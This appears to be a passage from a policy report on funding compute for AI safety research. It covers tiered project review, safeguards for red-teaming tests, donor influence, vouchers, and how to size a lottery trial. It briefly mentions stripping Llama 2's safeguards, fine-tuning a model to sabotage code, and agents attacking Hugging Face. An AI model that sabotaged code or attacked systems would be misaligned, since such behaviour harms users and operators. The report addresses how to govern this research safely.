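The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, proposed tiered review for NAIRR before the pilot began. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, argued that projects with more compute should face more scrutiny. More compute generally produces more capable models, which have more uses, both good and bad. Compute is also easier to measure than a model's eventual effects.

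In the lowest tier, researchers would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would make spot checks. In the highest tier, they would follow the US government's risk management framework for AI, go through a longer review and agree on rules for publication. NAIRR could also require outside audits, or let a few dozen researchers try the model first and pay them for finding flaws. Whittlestone and colleagues recommended similar tiers for AIRR. They also wanted suppliers of very large amounts of compute to check who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

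Heim and Anderljung suggest basing the thresholds on a fraction of the compute used to train leading models. One per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 6.6 × 10²³ operations, or about 470,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The full pre-training study and most of the British awards described earlier are smaller than that.

A rule based only on size would miss some of the riskiest safety work. In one study that CAIS supported, researchers removed most of Llama 2's safeguards for a few hundred dollars. Heim and Anderljung recognise that compute can't be the only test, and suggest stricter rules for high-risk uses such as health care and lower thresholds in fields such as protein folding, where leading models need much less compute.

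The table applies both approaches to four kinds of safety project, with a size threshold of 470,000 hours.

| Project | Review based on size alone | Review that also considers the work |
|---|---|---|
| Studying an open model's activations (800 GPU-hours) | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |
| Fine-tuning a model to sabotage code (400 GPU-hours) | Lowest tier | Short expert review and secure storage for the model |
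| Testing whether agents can break into computers (a few thousand GPU-hours) | Lowest tier | Expert review, isolated machines and imitation targets |
| Full pre-training study (100,000 GPU-hours) | Lowest tier | Review of what the team will release |

A general ban on harmful outputs would be simpler, but it would exclude much legitimate research. To test whether a model's safeguards work, someone has to try to defeat them. A scheme could admit such tests under these conditions:

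1. The applicant declares the harmful behaviour it plans to produce, in a confidential part of the form.
2. A specialist reads that part. In Britain, AISI could supply one.
3. The operator gives the team a written exemption from its usage policy, listing the tests it allows.
4. The team's jobs run without internet access, on machines separated from other users' work, and any passwords or target systems are imitations.
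5. A named person can stop the jobs at any hour.
6. The team and the operator agree in advance whether to delete the resulting model or where to store it.

The fourth condition matters most when agents can run code. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an operator shouldn't assume an ordinary test environment will contain such agents. An operator that can't separate the machines properly should refuse tests of hacking ability and accept work that only produces text.

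If the review takes months, teams will probably describe their projects vaguely to avoid it. An early warning of this would be spot checks that find teams running jobs unlike those in their applications.

### Compute from the companies under study

Companies that develop AI models also donate compute and credits, which gives them some influence over the people who study those models. Gil and Jha describe a related problem in academia, where many researchers can work at a large scale only by collaborating with companies. This pulls their work towards the companies' immediate interests, and they can't always publish the results.

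A public body can weaken donors' influence by collecting donations in a common pool before anyone applies. The donors would have no seat on the committee that awards the credits and no right to see proposals. NAIRR doesn't go this far, since it includes its donors in the committee that matches projects to resources.

Donors should also commit their credits for the full length of each project, because a company could otherwise cut off a critical study halfway through. A small cash reserve would let the body replace any credits a team lost.

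The award terms should give researchers the right to publish. A developer may need time to fix a security flaw before the details are public, so the terms could let it see a draft and ask for a delay of up to 90 days. The developer should have no power to change the conclusions. Even a narrow right to remove details can matter a lot, as METR found with its report on Anthropic.

These rules can't remove all pressure, because a researcher who hopes for more credits may avoid upsetting the donor. The body could compare how often grantees publish unfavourable results about the donor's models and about other companies' models. With only a few projects, the comparison would be weak.

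### Whether public compute subsidises the cloud companies

Davies and Vipra worry more broadly that private companies will capture most of the value of public compute. Vouchers may simply pass public money to established cloud companies. Some of their interviewees described governments paying, inefficiently or unnecessarily, for deals between large domestic AI companies and large foreign chip suppliers. A state-owned machine has the same problem, since the government has to buy the chips from a very concentrated industry.

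They recommend that independent bodies allocate compute, with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies, and that officials face a waiting period before they can work for firms they have dealt with. They would also test smaller suppliers' hardware on public machines and consider making users publish their findings. They don't think public compute can fix the market by itself, so they also want competition authorities to act, for instance by requiring fair access to CUDA.

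Davies and Vipra also set out much of the case for vouchers. Vouchers use machines that already exist, can save money if the government buys well, and leave some of the risk with private suppliers. The government also doesn't have to predict which hardware researchers will need. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer, for example, has no GPUs, and some now consider that the wrong choice because the machine is poorly suited to AI work.

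A defender could add that paying a company for a service isn't a subsidy unless the price is too high. The sums are also small. NSF had put about $30 million into the NAIRR pilot by early 2025, while Davies and Vipra mention hundreds of billions of dollars pledged for US computing infrastructure in the first weeks of that year. A safety scheme worth a few million dollars would hardly change any company's market power, whether it bought chips or cloud time.

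The criticism therefore applies more to large industrial schemes than to a small one for safety research. A safety funder should worry more about dependence, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services and also develop AI models or have close ties to companies that do. Vouchers that researchers can spend with several suppliers, including some with no stake in the models under study, would reduce that risk.

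### What usage and paper counts leave out

A scheme can easily report how many compute hours its users consumed and how many papers they published, but these numbers don't show what the users would have done without the award. Vouchers are hard to judge for the same reason.

It is hard to tell which papers relied on a supercomputer. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) describes a facility that gave 1,405 people access between 2014 and 2024. The study could match them to 843 authors, who published 10,709 papers in those years. Users also publish work that doesn't need a supercomputer, so counting every paper would have greatly overstated the facility's contribution. The study therefore had to check the text of the papers for evidence that the authors had used a supercomputer, but it could get the full text of only 1,859.

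### Evaluations of public research computing

Researchers have tried to estimate how much supercomputers add to research output by comparing universities that have them with universities that don't. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) studied departments in eight subjects at American universities in 2005–06. It counted a university as having a supercomputer if one of its machines had appeared on a list of the world's 500 fastest between 2000 and 2006. It measured how many papers and doctorates each department produced, given its number of staff and its new graduate students' test scores.

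Chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history departments with a local supercomputer were more efficient than those without one, but computer science, economics and English departments were not. The results for biology were mixed. Chemistry departments with a supercomputer were twice as efficient, and civil engineering departments were 35% more efficient, according to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015). Apon and colleagues say that their method can't show cause and effect, so productive universities may simply have been more likely to buy supercomputers. The computer science result is also a poor guide to AI research today, because the data come from before GPU-trained neural networks became popular.

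An earlier study by Apon's group linked supercomputers to universities receiving more NSF funding and publishing more papers than their past averages. University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* reports that a one-off investment lost its value quickly, with a change visible after two years. A scheme that buys one machine and never upgrades it may therefore be useful only for a short time.

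*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) has stronger evidence on cause and effect, though from a distant period. It traces when 184 American universities installed their first computers, between 1951 and 1969. Within each university, it compares subjects that had relied heavily on manual calculation in the early 1940s with subjects that hadn't, then tests whether the gap changed more at universities with a computer than at those still waiting for one. This removes the effects of anything that helped all subjects at a university equally, such as a richer donor or a better president.

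After ten years, publications in the calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences had risen by about 15% relative to the other areas, and citations per paper were about 22% higher. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% and 32%. Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that computers helped most where researchers already had good questions but couldn't do the calculations.

That supports giving compute to projects that can show they lack it. But a university's first computer was a much bigger change than 10,000 extra GPU-hours would be for a team that already has four GPUs, so the percentages aren't a basis for predicting what an award will achieve.

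*Powering Innovation* (Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang, 2026), a comparison over time, also found that universities with high-performance computing became more efficient at producing research, partly because the machines attracted leading researchers. If those researchers came from other universities, some of one university's gain was another's loss, and a national funder should not count that part.

### Comparing winners and losers of a lottery

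All of these studies cover universities or departments. To learn what an award does for a single team, a funder needs a group of similar teams that didn't get one, which a lottery creates. The Dutch innovation voucher scheme described earlier used a lottery, but no public compute scheme appears to have published a similar comparison. UKRI could publish one using the lottery in its 2026 open access call.

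The trial would have five steps:

1. Before the draw, every applicant writes down the question its project will answer and agrees to a follow-up, win or lose.
2. Reviewers remove weak proposals, and the funder draws lots among the rest. It records the odds in each pool.
3. Eighteen months later, the funder asks both groups what they produced and what compute they found elsewhere.
4. Judges who don't know who won decide whether each project has published a sound answer to its question. A negative result counts.
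5. The funder compares everyone who entered the draw, including winners who never used their hours and losers who rented their own chips. If the odds differed between pools, it compares winners and losers within each pool first.

Eighteen months leaves time for a one-year award and for writing up the results. Projects in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted about five months on average, so an earlier check could work for small awards. The funder should also record whether other researchers used the results and whether the team is still working on safety, but it should name one main outcome in advance so that it can't later pick whichever measure looks best.

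### How many projects a trial needs

Suppose a share *p* of winners and a share *q* of losers answer their question. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the trial needs roughly:

- Projects in each group = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The table assumes that 40% of losers would succeed anyway, a figure that a funder should replace with its own estimate.

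| Winners who succeed | Projects in each group | GPU-hours, at 10,000 per winner |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 400,000 |
| 60% | 95 | 950,000 |
| 50% | 385 | 3.85 million |

The scheme would award the hours in any case, so they add nothing to the cost of measuring its effect. If judging takes one day per project at Geodesic's rate, following up 190 projects would cost about $160,000, or 5% of the value of the 950,000 hours. The groups can also differ in size. With three losers for every winner, 64 winners and 190 losers would measure the effect about as precisely as 95 of each, and the scheme would need only 640,000 hours.

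Citations would be a much worse main outcome, because detecting a difference as small as the 3.5 percentile points that Chen and colleagues found would require more than 1,000 papers in each group.

The effect of an award is harder to detect when some losers find compute elsewhere and some winners don't use theirs. Suppose using the compute raises a team's chance of success from 40% to 60%, but a fifth of winners don't use their hours and a fifth of losers get similar compute from another source. The success rates would then be 56% for winners and 44% for losers, and the trial would need about 270 projects in each group instead of 95.

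Safety research alone may not have enough projects for a trial. Britain's 2026 call can fund at most 160 projects on all topics. If one in 20 lottery entrants worked on safety, a trial with 190 projects would include about ten safety projects, so its result would describe AI research in general. To measure the effect on safety research, a safety funder would have to run its own lottery for small awards or combine several years' results from Britain and the US.

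The result would also apply only to the kind of proposal that entered the draw. Under UKRI's rules, the best proposals may all be funded without a draw, so there would be no similar unfunded proposals to compare them with. Winners may also share code or models that help the losers, which would make the award look less useful than it was.

A trial with only these two groups can't show whether cash would have worked better. To find out, the funder could add a third group and give each team in it $35,000, the market value of 10,000 H100-hours. This would test whether money or compute limits the teams, but the difference in effect between two useful kinds of support is likely to be small. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other succeeded, the trial would need about 385 projects in each group to detect the difference. With only 40 in each, it would miss a real difference of 20 percentage points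 more than half the time, so finding no effect in a small trial isn't a good reason to close a scheme.
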